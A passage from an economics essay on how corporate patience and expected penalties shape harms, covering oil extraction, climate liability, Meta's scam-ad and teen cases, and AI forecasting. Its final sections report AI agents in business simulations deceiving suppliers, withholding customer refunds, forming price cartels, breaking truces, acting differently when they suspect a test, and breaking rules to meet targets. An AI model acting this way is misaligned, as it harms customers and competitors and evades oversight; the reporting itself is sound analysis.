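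| | Pump now | Wait, at 10% | Wait, at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax expected | $40 | $23 | $49 |
| $20 tax expected in ten years | $40 | $15 | $33 |

With no tax, an owner with a discount rate above about 4% pumps a barrel of oil now, while a more patient owner waits. Waiting delays the warming from that barrel, but prevents it only if nobody ever pumps the oil.

Hotelling's theory also predicts that the profit on a barrel will end up rising at the rate of interest. If it were going to rise more slowly, owners would sell now and invest the money, and the extra oil would push today's price down. If it were going to rise faster, they would hold oil back. Oil and mineral prices haven't followed this pattern closely, partly because companies keep finding new deposits and cheaper ways to extract them.

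Owners also have less control over when oil is extracted than the theory assumes. Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018), in *Hotelling under Pressure*, found that producers in Texas hardly changed the output of their existing wells when prices changed, because underground pressure largely determines how fast oil flows. Producers responded by drilling more or fewer new wells.

Patience can encourage drilling, because new wells and platforms cost a lot at the start and pay off over decades. Suppose a platform costs 100 and earns 10 a year for 25 years. An impatient company that discounts future earnings at 10% a year values them at about 91 today, so it doesn't build the platform. A patient company that uses a rate of 2% values them at about 195 and builds it.

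Evidence from different countries suggests that this effect can be the stronger one. An owner who might lose an oil field to confiscation has reason to behave like an owner with a high discount rate. In *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon (2000) found that this risk sped up the clearing of forests but slowed the extraction of oil, which requires years of investment before production begins, whereas clearing a forest takes little equipment. Countries with insecure ownership also differ in many other ways, but the result gives reason to doubt that more patient oil companies would produce less.

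### Pumping before the tax arrives

Expecting a carbon tax can also lead an owner to pump sooner. In the second row of the table, waiting is worth only $33 to the patient owner, so it pumps the barrel now instead of leaving it for ten years. The impatient owner would pump now with or without the tax. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox, because a policy meant to reduce emissions can increase them before it takes effect.

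The delay causes this, not the tax itself. If the government charged the $20 from today, pumping now would earn only $20, and the patient owner would wait. A later tax can still reduce total emissions if it takes more than $60 a barrel, because any oil still in the ground would then stay there.

Derek Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, found some evidence of the green paradox in the American coal market. When the Senate's effort to pass a climate law broke down in 2010, the price of coal for future delivery rose. Lemoine estimated that anticipation of the law had already raised carbon dioxide emissions by more than 12 million tons, about 0.2% of annual US emissions from energy, apparently because companies had less reason to store coal for later. Coal prices also fell in the years before American limits on sulfur dioxide took effect, but Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should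 We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, found no evidence that power plants used more high-sulfur coal during that time.

The effect is probably limited for oil too, since a company can't easily pump faster from its existing wells. Expecting a tax also discourages new projects. If a tax wiped out the platform's profits after ten years, the patient company would value the first ten years of profits at about 90 and wouldn't spend 100 to build the platform.

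### How much damage can be traced to one company?

To make an oil company pay for warming, a court would need to know how much of the damage the company caused. Callahan and Mankin's *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025) estimated this for 111 producers of oil, gas and coal. They ran a climate model with all the world's emissions, then again without those from one company, including the emissions from customers burning its fuel. The difference was that company's contribution to global warming. They then estimated how much hotter this contribution had made the five hottest days of the year in each region, and how much income people had lost as a result.

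Extreme heat caused by all 111 producers cost the world an estimated $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a likely range of $12–49 trillion. Chevron's estimated share was $1.98 trillion and ExxonMobil's was $1.91 trillion. The estimates leave out floods, storms and rising seas. They also depend heavily on one statistical relationship between hot days and economic growth, which is much of the reason the range is so wide.

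The result also depends on when the count begins. A producer responsible for 5% of the world's emissions since 1850 would have caused $4.2 trillion in losses. The figure drops to $3.3 trillion if the count starts in 1977, the reported year of Exxon's first accurate forecast, and to $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, when scientists were reaching a consensus. If a court held a company responsible from the time it knew about the danger, accurate early forecasts would increase what it owed, which is another reason to put off research, as DuPont did.

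Courts are unlikely to collect sums of this size. ExxonMobil's $1.91 trillion is far more than the company's market value, so even a company that large could not pay the full amount.

### What have the companies paid?

The companies have paid for almost none of this harm. *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (Insurance Journal, May 2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded, and none of those had led to liability damages. Later that month, a German court dismissed a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE because the flood risk to his house was too small. But the court accepted that German law could in principle make a large emitter pay for climate damage abroad.

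In the most important American case, *Suncor v. Boulder*, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor over the local costs of climate change. The case spent more than eight years in lower courts (KUNC, *Boulder's climate case gets its most consequential audience yet*, 2026). The Supreme Court heard it on October 5, 2026. The companies want the justices to block the suit because they say federal law bars such claims under state law. The Trump administration sided with the companies (Thakore and Kim, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*, 2026).

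Kusnetz (2026) writes in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling, which should come by the summer of 2027, could decide whether more than two dozen similar cases go ahead. If Boulder wins, it will still have to prove its case at trial. If it loses, p will fall sharply for every oil company in the United States, and better climate science won't raise it again unless the law changes.

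Some states have tried to charge the companies without taking them to court. Vermont passed the first "climate superfund" law in 2024, and New York followed later that year with a law to collect $75 billion over 25 years. Both laws charge large fossil fuel producers according to their past emissions. The federal government sued both states in May 2025 to block the laws.

Unlike the tobacco settlement payments, these charges don't depend on current sales. Companies would therefore find them harder to pass on to customers, but selling less oil wouldn't reduce what they owe. The laws would deter future emissions only if companies came to expect more such charges.

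The amounts sought from oil companies are small compared with the estimated $28 trillion in damage. Multnomah County in Oregon is suing oil companies for $50 billion over a 2021 heat wave that killed 69 people, according to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*. If the county and New York both collected the full amounts they seek, the total of $125 billion would be less than half of 1% of the damage. Much of the damage also fell on people in South America, Africa and Southeast Asia, who would receive none of this money.

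### The case for blaming the people who burn the fuel

Most of the emissions come from customers burning the fuel, and those customers got heat, light and travel in return. In 2018 a federal judge, William Alsup, dismissed lawsuits by San Francisco and Oakland partly for this reason, asking whether it was fair to blame the companies for supplying what everyone had demanded. An appeals court later revived the suits. Callahan and Mankin accept that fossil fuels have produced immense prosperity, but don't subtract it from their estimates of the damage.

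A related objection is that if ExxonMobil had sold less oil, other companies would have sold more. When Callahan and Mankin remove a company's emissions, they assume that nobody would have replaced its oil. If competitors would have replaced half of it, the company made only about half as much difference as they estimate. A Dutch appeals court used a similar argument in November 2024, when it overturned an order for Shell to cut its emissions by 45%. The court accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but doubted that selling less fuel would reduce global emissions if other companies took over the sales.

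These are strong reasons not to blame ExxonMobil for the whole $1.91 trillion. They don't show that the harm is justified, because the people who gain from the fuel are often not those who suffer from the heat. Callahan and Mankin compare the companies to a drug maker that fails to warn about side effects, even though its medicine may do a lot of good. Customers also had no say in what the companies told the public. If those statements delayed limits on emissions, the companies share responsibility for the extra warming, though nobody has a reliable estimate of the delay's length.

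A carbon tax would avoid much of the argument over blame, and it would apply equally to any competitor that tried to replace the oil another company stopped producing.

### Why BP and Shell retreated from their targets

In 2020 BP said it would cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It reduced the target to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025. At the same time, it raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year. In 2024 Shell dropped a 2035 target for reducing the emissions from each unit of energy it sells.

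Impatient investors may partly explain why BP changed its plans. The activist hedge fund Elliott had bought a stake in BP and was pressing it to raise its returns. But BP's chief executive at the time, Murray Auchincloss, said the company had been too optimistic about how fast the world would move away from fossil fuels. If that was the reason, BP had revised its forecast of energy markets and policy, not necessarily of the climate, and a more patient company with the same new forecast might well have invested in the same oil fields.

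## What do social media companies do with forecasts of harm and of fines?

Exxon's scientists predicted how much the world would warm, but not how much Exxon would have to pay for it. Staff at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, have estimated both how much the company earns from a harmful activity and how much governments might fine it. We can put these figures directly into the decision rule.

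The figures are about advertisements for scams and banned goods, such as fake investment schemes, illegal online casinos and banned medical products. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported them in November 2025 from internal documents, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints his articles. In 2026 Meta also faced much larger bills over its teenage users' health and, in a separate case, over Facebook users' privacy.

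### When the fine is smaller than the revenue

These are the main estimates in the documents:

| Meta's internal figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from ads for scams and banned goods, 2024 | $16 billion (10.1% of the total) |
| Revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" | $3.5 billion every six months |
| Penalties it expected to pay over scam ads | up to $1 billion |
| Most revenue that vetting advertisers could cost, first half of 2025 | about $135 million (0.15% of the total) |

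In the decision rule, C is what Meta would lose by refusing the ads and F is the penalty for running them. The ads with higher legal risk bring in about $7 billion a year, and staff expected penalties of at most $1 billion. They treated fines as certain, so p is 1. Even if Meta had to pay tomorrow, the fine would equal only about seven weeks of revenue from these ads, so there is no break-even probability. Staff made a similar comparison in November 2024 and concluded that six months of this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads."

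If Meta plans further ahead, refusing the ads looks even worse financially. If the revenue would otherwise continue indefinitely, Meta would be giving up $7 billion every year to avoid a single fine. The lost revenue is worth $70 billion today at a discount rate of 10%, and $350 billion at 2%, while the fine is worth no more than $1 billion at either rate. If governments fined Meta $1 billion every year instead, the fines would still equal only a seventh of the lost revenue at any discount rate.

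Refusing the ads would cost Meta less than the full $7 billion, because it sells its advertising space by auction. When it turns away a fraudster, another advertiser can take the space, usually for less money. But Meta would still lose at least $1 billion in a single year unless other advertisers replaced more than about 86% of the $7 billion. Refusing the ads might also increase revenue later, since Google found that people who see bad ads learn to ignore ads in general. Meta's staff recognized in 2022 that scam ads were bad for users, but classed them as a "low severity" problem.

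The victims probably lose more than Meta earns, because fraudsters wouldn't spend billions on ads unless they expected to take more from the people who respond. In May 2025, Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, wonders how many of these involved only a WhatsApp conversation.

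Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents give a selective view and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

The 10.1% may well be too high, but only a large error would change the result. If staff also overestimated the revenue from the ads with higher legal risk, and it was really half as much, those ads would still earn $3.5 billion a year, compared with a fine of up to $1 billion.

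### Which scams did Meta fight?

Meta did plan to reduce the ads. In October 2024, executives showed its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. They then aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, and to 5.8% in 2027. Meta was growing so fast that it could meet these targets and still keep most of the money. At 7.3% of Meta's 2025 revenue, the ads would bring in $14.7 billion, compared with $16 billion in 2024.

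The team that vetted suspicious advertisers also had a budget for lost revenue. In the first half of 2025, it couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, including revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers. Uren comments that a company willing to give up only $135 million to address a $16 billion problem will leave it largely unsolved. The $135 million covers six months and the $16 billion covers a year, but doubling the smaller figure makes little difference. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

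Meta worked hardest where regulators were about to act, even though fines cost it little, probably because regulators can do more than fine a company. For example, a government could require Meta to check the identity of every advertiser, which might reduce its revenue every year. According to the November 2024 document, Meta's leaders decided not to do more vetting voluntarily, and to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

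Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have reduced fraud much faster. In 2024 these advertisers spent more than $18 billion on ads aimed at people in other countries, and Meta's staff calculated that about 19% of the money came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, after a "follow-up from Zuck" mentioned in one document, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

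Meta gave priority to victims who could cost it business. In 2022 it told staff to focus on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands, since these scams might upset public figures and advertisers. By 2023 ordinary users were sending in about 100,000 valid reports each week about fraudsters messaging them, and safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. This fits the reputation argument, because a big advertiser can take its money elsewhere, while a user who loses her savings is worth little to Meta and may keep using Facebook anyway.

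### The 2026 cases over teenagers

In the lawsuits over teenagers, states and families accuse Meta of designing its apps with features that keep young people scrolling at the expense of their mental health, and of hiding the risks. Meta denies wrongdoing.

Meta lost two jury trials in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury ordered it to pay $375 million in a child safety case, and a judge added $567 million in August, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). In Los Angeles, a jury awarded a plaintiff $6 million after finding that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users about the risks. Both companies have appealed, according to *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Scientific American, 2026).

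A larger trial began in Oakland, California, on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of breaking consumer protection laws, and 29 states accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. On August 25 the states' lawyers showed Francesco Fogu, an Instagram design director, a 2023 presentation he helped write about responding to government rules. One slide read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine," according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). Fogu said he didn't remember writing it.

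The next day Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. It agreed to pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and about $5.3 billion more if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Half of the extra money depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. State officials put the total at $17 billion, not $18 billion. The difference is apparently Texas's share, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

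Meta (2026) describes how the main limits for users under 18 would change if both rivals joined:

| | From the start | If YouTube and TikTok join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long Meta must keep both | Five years | Ten years |

Most of the other changes last ten years regardless. Meta will mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, and let teenagers choose a feed that an algorithm hasn't personalized. It must also get better at detecting users who lie about their age. An independent auditor will check its compliance every year for five years.

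### How much does the settlement cost Meta?

The guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

According to the Associated Press (2026), the states had been seeking around $200 billion, nearly sixteen times the guaranteed sum. The four states at the trial never gave an official figure. Meta told the court that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, almost as much as the company was worth, but legal experts thought this unlikely or impossible.

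Meta recorded a $9.9 billion charge for the settlement in its third-quarter accounts (The Straits Times, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*, 2026). Discounting $12.7 billion at about 5% a year over the ten years gives roughly the same figure. Without the charge, Meta's operating income for the quarter would have been $22.9 billion instead of $13 billion (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026).

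Even so, Meta's shares rose by more than 5% after it published those results. This isn't good evidence that the settlement was cheap, because investors were also reacting to a 26% rise in revenue, and Meta had already announced the charge in August. The shares hadn't fallen much in August either, but investors may have expected worse. Anyone who feared a $200 billion judgment would have been relieved by an $18 billion settlement. Investors also had plenty of time to anticipate a deal, since the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026).

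A more patient Meta might have changed its apps sooner. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers. If its managers had foreseen the settlement that year, with ten equal payments starting in 2027, they would have valued its cost at about $4.8 billion using a discount rate of 10%, or $10.3 billion using 2%.

At a 10% discount rate, keeping the old design for another five years would have been worth it if the design earned more than $1.3 billion a year in extra profit. At 2%, the threshold would have been $2.2 billion. A more patient company would have decided differently only if the extra profit was between those two figures. We don't know what it was, but $2.2 billion is only about 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

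This calculation leaves out New Mexico's penalties and thousands of pending lawsuits by families and school districts, with the next federal trial due in February 2027. If Meta ends up paying much more, a patient company would have had a stronger reason to act in 2021. But the calculation also assumes that managers were certain they would have to pay, when in 2021 they could reasonably have hoped to win.

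### New Mexico's $25 billion privacy penalty

Meta's largest bill is for misleading people about privacy and other policies on Facebook. In 2021 New Mexico sued the company over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. On September 25, 2026, a jury found that 26 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading. Some were about who could see users' data, and others about hate speech and misinformation.

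The jury multiplied the number of statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them, which gave more than 43 million violations. State law allows a penalty of $5,000 for each, or about $219 billion in total. On October 21 Judge Francis Mathew ruled that the law would justify the full amount but set the penalty at $25 billion. He noted that Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified users of only two apps out of thousands.

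As of late October, Meta was planning to appeal. Legal experts think it has a good chance of reducing the penalty, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026). Meta's best argument may be that the state never proved that any particular person saw or relied on the statements. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, also suspects that the jury counted the same people many times.

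An appeal could take three or four years, but Meta has little to gain from the delay because the bill grows by 15% a year until Meta pays. If that interest doesn't compound, the bill would reach $40 billion after four years. Even at a discount rate of 10%, that is equivalent to about $27 billion today, which is more than Meta would owe if it paid now. A high interest rate can make an impatient company take a late payment seriously. But the interest started only at the judgment, when some of the statements were already more than ten years old.

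The penalty would have been very hard to forecast. Hendricks reports that Meta settled the privacy claims of 46 other states and two territories this summer for $459 million. New Mexico, with about 2.1 million people, may collect more than fifty times that amount. A manager who carefully estimated F when the scandal broke could still have been wrong by tens of billions of dollars.

New Mexico's lawyers argued that Meta would change its behavior only if the penalty was large enough to affect its share price. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that the shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement, although Meta was also due to publish its results that afternoon. A small reaction makes sense if investors expect an appeals court to cut the penalty.

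### Did liability work late, or did Meta pay a price worth paying?

State officials call the August settlement the biggest consumer protection win since the tobacco settlements of the 1990s, according to News From The States. They have a good case, because the states took only five years from the newspaper reports to win limits on the features they had complained about, whereas DuPont's largest settlement came 33 years after its managers met. The settlement may also deter other companies, since Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, warned TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat that they were next.

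Critics think Meta can afford the sum. In *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’* (Gioino, 2026), Jess Nall, a lawyer who has spent 25 years defending technology companies, says it is "not really all that big" when paid over ten years. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, said it was nowhere near in proportion to Meta's effect on society. He calculated that it comes to about $40 or $50 per person, around a tenth of what New Mexico won in its own child safety case.

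The payments also do little to change what Meta does next. Unlike the tobacco companies' payments under the 1998 agreement, they don't rise with sales, so Meta owes the states the same amount however long teenagers spend on its apps.

The design changes are harder to dismiss as a business expense. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that the agreement makes them legally binding, so Meta can't keep the old design by paying more. Unless parents change the default settings, teenagers will lose access to most of Instagram at midnight, however much Meta would have earned from their continued use.

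How much this helps depends partly on parents, who can lift the limits. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, worried about teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to supervise them. She still approved the deal the day she received it, saying she wouldn't prolong such complicated litigation "for a tweak."

Researchers disagree about how harmful social media is, so nobody can say whether $18 billion roughly matches the harm. Scientific American mentions research that finds social media roughly as addictive as gambling, but also evidence that young people who use it in moderation have higher well-being than those who don't use it at all. A court that overestimated the harm could push companies to remove features that many teenagers enjoy safely.

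The view that Meta treats fines as a price fits the scam ads better. Meta's staff compared the revenue from those ads with the likely fine, and the August settlement changes neither figure. Rob Leathern, a former Facebook director, has suggested making platforms give up whatever they earn from scam ads, which would remove the gain from running them even if the fine stayed small.

### What if teenagers just switch to another app?

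Meta explains the clause about its rivals by saying that when one app restricts teenagers, "they simply move to another." If so, competition could stop a company from making a change it would accept if its rivals made it too.

Suppose an app could limit teenagers' use. The limit would cost the app 2 a year in lost advertising if its rivals adopted the same limit, and 5 a year if they didn't, because many teenagers would leave for other apps. After ten years, the limit would also start to save the app 4 a year, because fewer users would burn out and fewer families would sue. All of these amounts would continue indefinitely, and the table gives their value today.

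| | At 10% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from the limit | 15 | 164 |
| Cost if rivals also adopt it | 20 | 100 |
| Cost if rivals don't | 50 | 250 |

An impatient company refuses the limit whether or not its rivals accept it. A patient company accepts it if its rivals do, but refuses to go first. If each company waits for the others, teenagers get no limit, even when all the companies plan decades ahead.

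An informal agreement between the companies might not last. If the others kept to the limit, a company that dropped it could attract the teenagers they turned away. It might gain from this even at a discount rate of 2%.

The settlement deals with this by giving the states a reason to pursue Meta's rivals. If YouTube and TikTok join, the states collect up to $5.3 billion more from Meta, plus matching payments from the other two companies. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute thinks both have every incentive to join, to avoid being sued. Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether they would, because neither is a party to the case.

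Meta benefits from the clause even if nobody joins, because it keeps the $5.3 billion and the looser limits. Nall adds that the clause supports an argument Meta has made throughout the litigation, that nobody can prove which app harmed a teenager who uses several. Meta's claim about switching is plausible, but the company has obvious reasons to make it.

A law that applies to every large app would avoid the problem of who goes first. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers Meta's apps, TikTok and YouTube. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaks this law, citing features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. TikTok can contest the finding before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission also opened an investigation into Facebook and Instagram in 2024, partly over similar concerns. It can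 fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta that would be about $12 billion, nearly as much as the guaranteed payments to the American states over ten years.

Competition explains much less about the scam ads. In April 2025, Meta's staff concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on its platforms than on Google. Consultants hired by Meta found that TikTok, too, was stricter than Meta with Chinese advertisers. Meta could have done much more to keep fraudsters out without becoming stricter than its main rivals.

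## What changes when AI does the forecasting and makes the decisions?

Meta's staff estimated the company's revenue from scam ads and its likely fines, and its executives decided how many of the ads to stop. In an AI-driven firm, AI would make the forecasts and a large share of the decisions. It might predict harms and penalties more accurately than people do, and whoever sets it up could tell it how much weight to give the distant future.

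### How well does AI forecast?

ForecastBench is a running contest in which AI systems and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, put probabilities on future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. This was earlier than November 2026, the institute's central estimate in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

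AI systems do especially well on the questions about data series such as share prices. Other questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and Cassi's system also ranked slightly above the typical superforecaster on these. The comparison is somewhat uncertain, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from their old scores.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more serious problem with the market questions. Forecasters are given the market's current price, and none of the 527 in the contest by August 2026 reliably beat it. A good score may therefore mostly reflect skill at judging when to trust the market, which doesn't help with a question that has no market, such as whether a town will sue a particular factory in 2046.

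ForecastBench also tests short-range forecasts. A system joins the main ranking 50 days after it submits its predictions, whereas DuPont's managers would have needed to predict in 1984 what a court might make them pay in 2017. These systems haven't existed long enough for anyone to test a forecast that far ahead.

An AI system could improve a company's estimate of its chance of getting caught even if the system couldn't predict events thirty years ahead. Much of the relevant information can already be found, such as how many inspectors a region has and how often similar lawsuits have succeeded.

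### AI shopkeepers, real and simulated

In 2025, Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value. Anthropic later eliminated most of the loss-making weeks by using newer models and better software. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Claude still made legal mistakes and customers still manipulated it.

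Andon Labs, which helped to run the shop, later leased a store in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna, also based on Claude, $100,000 to run it. After five months, $60,000 was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who felt that he was more or less running the place himself while the AI kept a checklist. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written.

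AI agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It has to choose stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers and cope with late deliveries. The score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, finished with a record average of $11,182.

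In another version, called the Arena, several agents run competing machines in the same place and can email, pay and trade with one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won the July 2026 round with about $7,400. Opus 5 made about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made about $3,200.

### What the agents did to make money

Opus 5 treated its customers badly. It paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs of the Arena, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, it wrote in its reasoning that ignoring refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty. It also invented quotes from rival suppliers to get better prices.

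The agents cheated one another too. Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost them all $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. In February 2026, Futurism reported that an earlier Claude model had steered its competitors to expensive suppliers and organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

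The decision rule predicts most of this behavior. Agents could complain to the simulated management, but every complaint got the same automated reply and nobody acted on any of them. The probability of paying a penalty was therefore close to zero, and an agent that counted only its own profit had no reason to pay refunds unless unhappy customers stopped buying.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that some models may follow the rule more closely than that. Another Claude model, Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a business simulation and lied to a supplier, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that its limits depended on how easily someone could detect the act rather than how much harm it did. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.8 turned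 down a chance to cheat, its reasoning was usually about the risk of punishment, whereas an older model had written about integrity. An agent like that would behave well only under close supervision. But this is a guess based on a small number of transcripts, and Andon Labs cautions against reading too much into one test.

Cheating didn't reliably increase earnings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices, and it finished ahead of Fable 5. Sol won the July round despite paying far more in refunds than Opus 5. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, but much of the shortfall was unrelated to honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as its predecessor, and it often left its machine mostly empty.

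We can't tell from these simulations how often an AI agent would cheat real customers. The agents often recognized that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 gave this as a reason to skip a payment. A model might behave better with real people, or worse if it believed nobody was testing it. The instructions also rewarded only making money. In one version of the Arena, described in *Andon Labs*, the prompt included a threat to shut down agents that made less than the others. A real company would have lawyers and customers who can sue, and people still approve Luna's decisions.

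### Breaking rules to hit a target

American companies release more toxic chemicals in years when they only just meet their earnings forecasts. AI agents can also break rules to meet a target. In 2025 Miles Li and colleagues gave 12 models 40 tasks in which an agent could reach a performance target by violating a legal, ethical or safety constraint. Nine of the models did so between 30% and 50% of the time. Rates across all 12 ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, so a company's choice of model could matter a great deal.

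Clear instructions also help. TechRepublic describes the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test in which AI models manage other AI systems. Explicitly telling the managers not to coerce the others reduced the worst behavior in every model tested. Companies that want their agents to behave well can use such an instruction, but a company that would rather not know how its agents meet their targets can leave it out.

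### Does a language model have a time horizon?

Economists measure people's patience by offering them a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Researchers now put the same choices to language models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calculates the value of each option by multiplying the reward by a weight that depends on the delay, and predicts that the model will choose the option with the higher value. By offering the model many pairs, researchers can work out how quickly the weight falls as the delay grows.

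A consistent chooser becomes more willing to wait when the later sum grows or the delay gets shorter. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models for this pattern with later sums of about $25, $55 and $85, and most did not show it. Those models may have no discount rate. The sums were also tiny by a company's standards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) notes that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so even a consistent answer about $85 might not carry over to a decision about a factory.

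A company can specify a time horizon in an AI model's instructions instead of relying on the model's default preferences. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told some AI sellers to give next period's profit 95% of the weight of this period's, and others to ignore the future. The two groups behaved very differently, in the ways economic theory predicts.

Using AI to forecast and make decisions would make it much easier to lengthen a company's planning horizon. Unlike the executives Roe wants to pay in long-held stock, an AI agent has no bonus or retirement to give it a reason to favor short-term results. But the people who write its instructions do, and an executive who wants a good result this year can tell the AI to aim for one.

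### When patience raises prices

Jensen thought maximizing long-run value would serve society well except where there are externalities or monopoly power. Patience often does too little to prevent harm from externalities, and it can cause harm through monopoly power by helping competitors keep prices high.

Suppose two companies sell the same product, and each earns 50 a year if both charge a high price. If one charges slightly less, it takes all the customers and earns almost 100 that year, but then its rival cuts prices too and neither makes a profit again.

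Let δ (delta) be the weight a company gives to next year's profit compared with this year's. Keeping the price high is worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

At δ = 0.5 this comes to 100, which is what the company would get by undercutting its rival. A more patient company does better by keeping the price high. With n equal sellers, each gets only 100/n a year, so it keeps the price high if

(100/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

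Two sellers therefore need a δ of at least 0.5, and five need at least 0.8. Since δ = 1/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate, up to 11 sellers could keep the price high at a rate of 10%, and up to 51 could at 2%.

The calculation assumes that the other companies take a year to respond to a price cut. If they respond the next day, undercutting them brings only one day of extra profit, and even an impatient company values tomorrow's profit nearly as much as today's. Software that changes prices quickly can therefore have much the same effect as a longer horizon.

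In practice, sellers also have to settle on a price and notice when one of them cuts it. Competitors who agree on prices are usually breaking the law, but they may be able to reach the same result without an agreement by watching one another's prices. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple learning algorithms can learn to charge more than the competitive price, even when they can't communicate and nobody has told them to cooperate. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each. The programs also learned to answer a price cut with a temporary price war, after which prices went back up.

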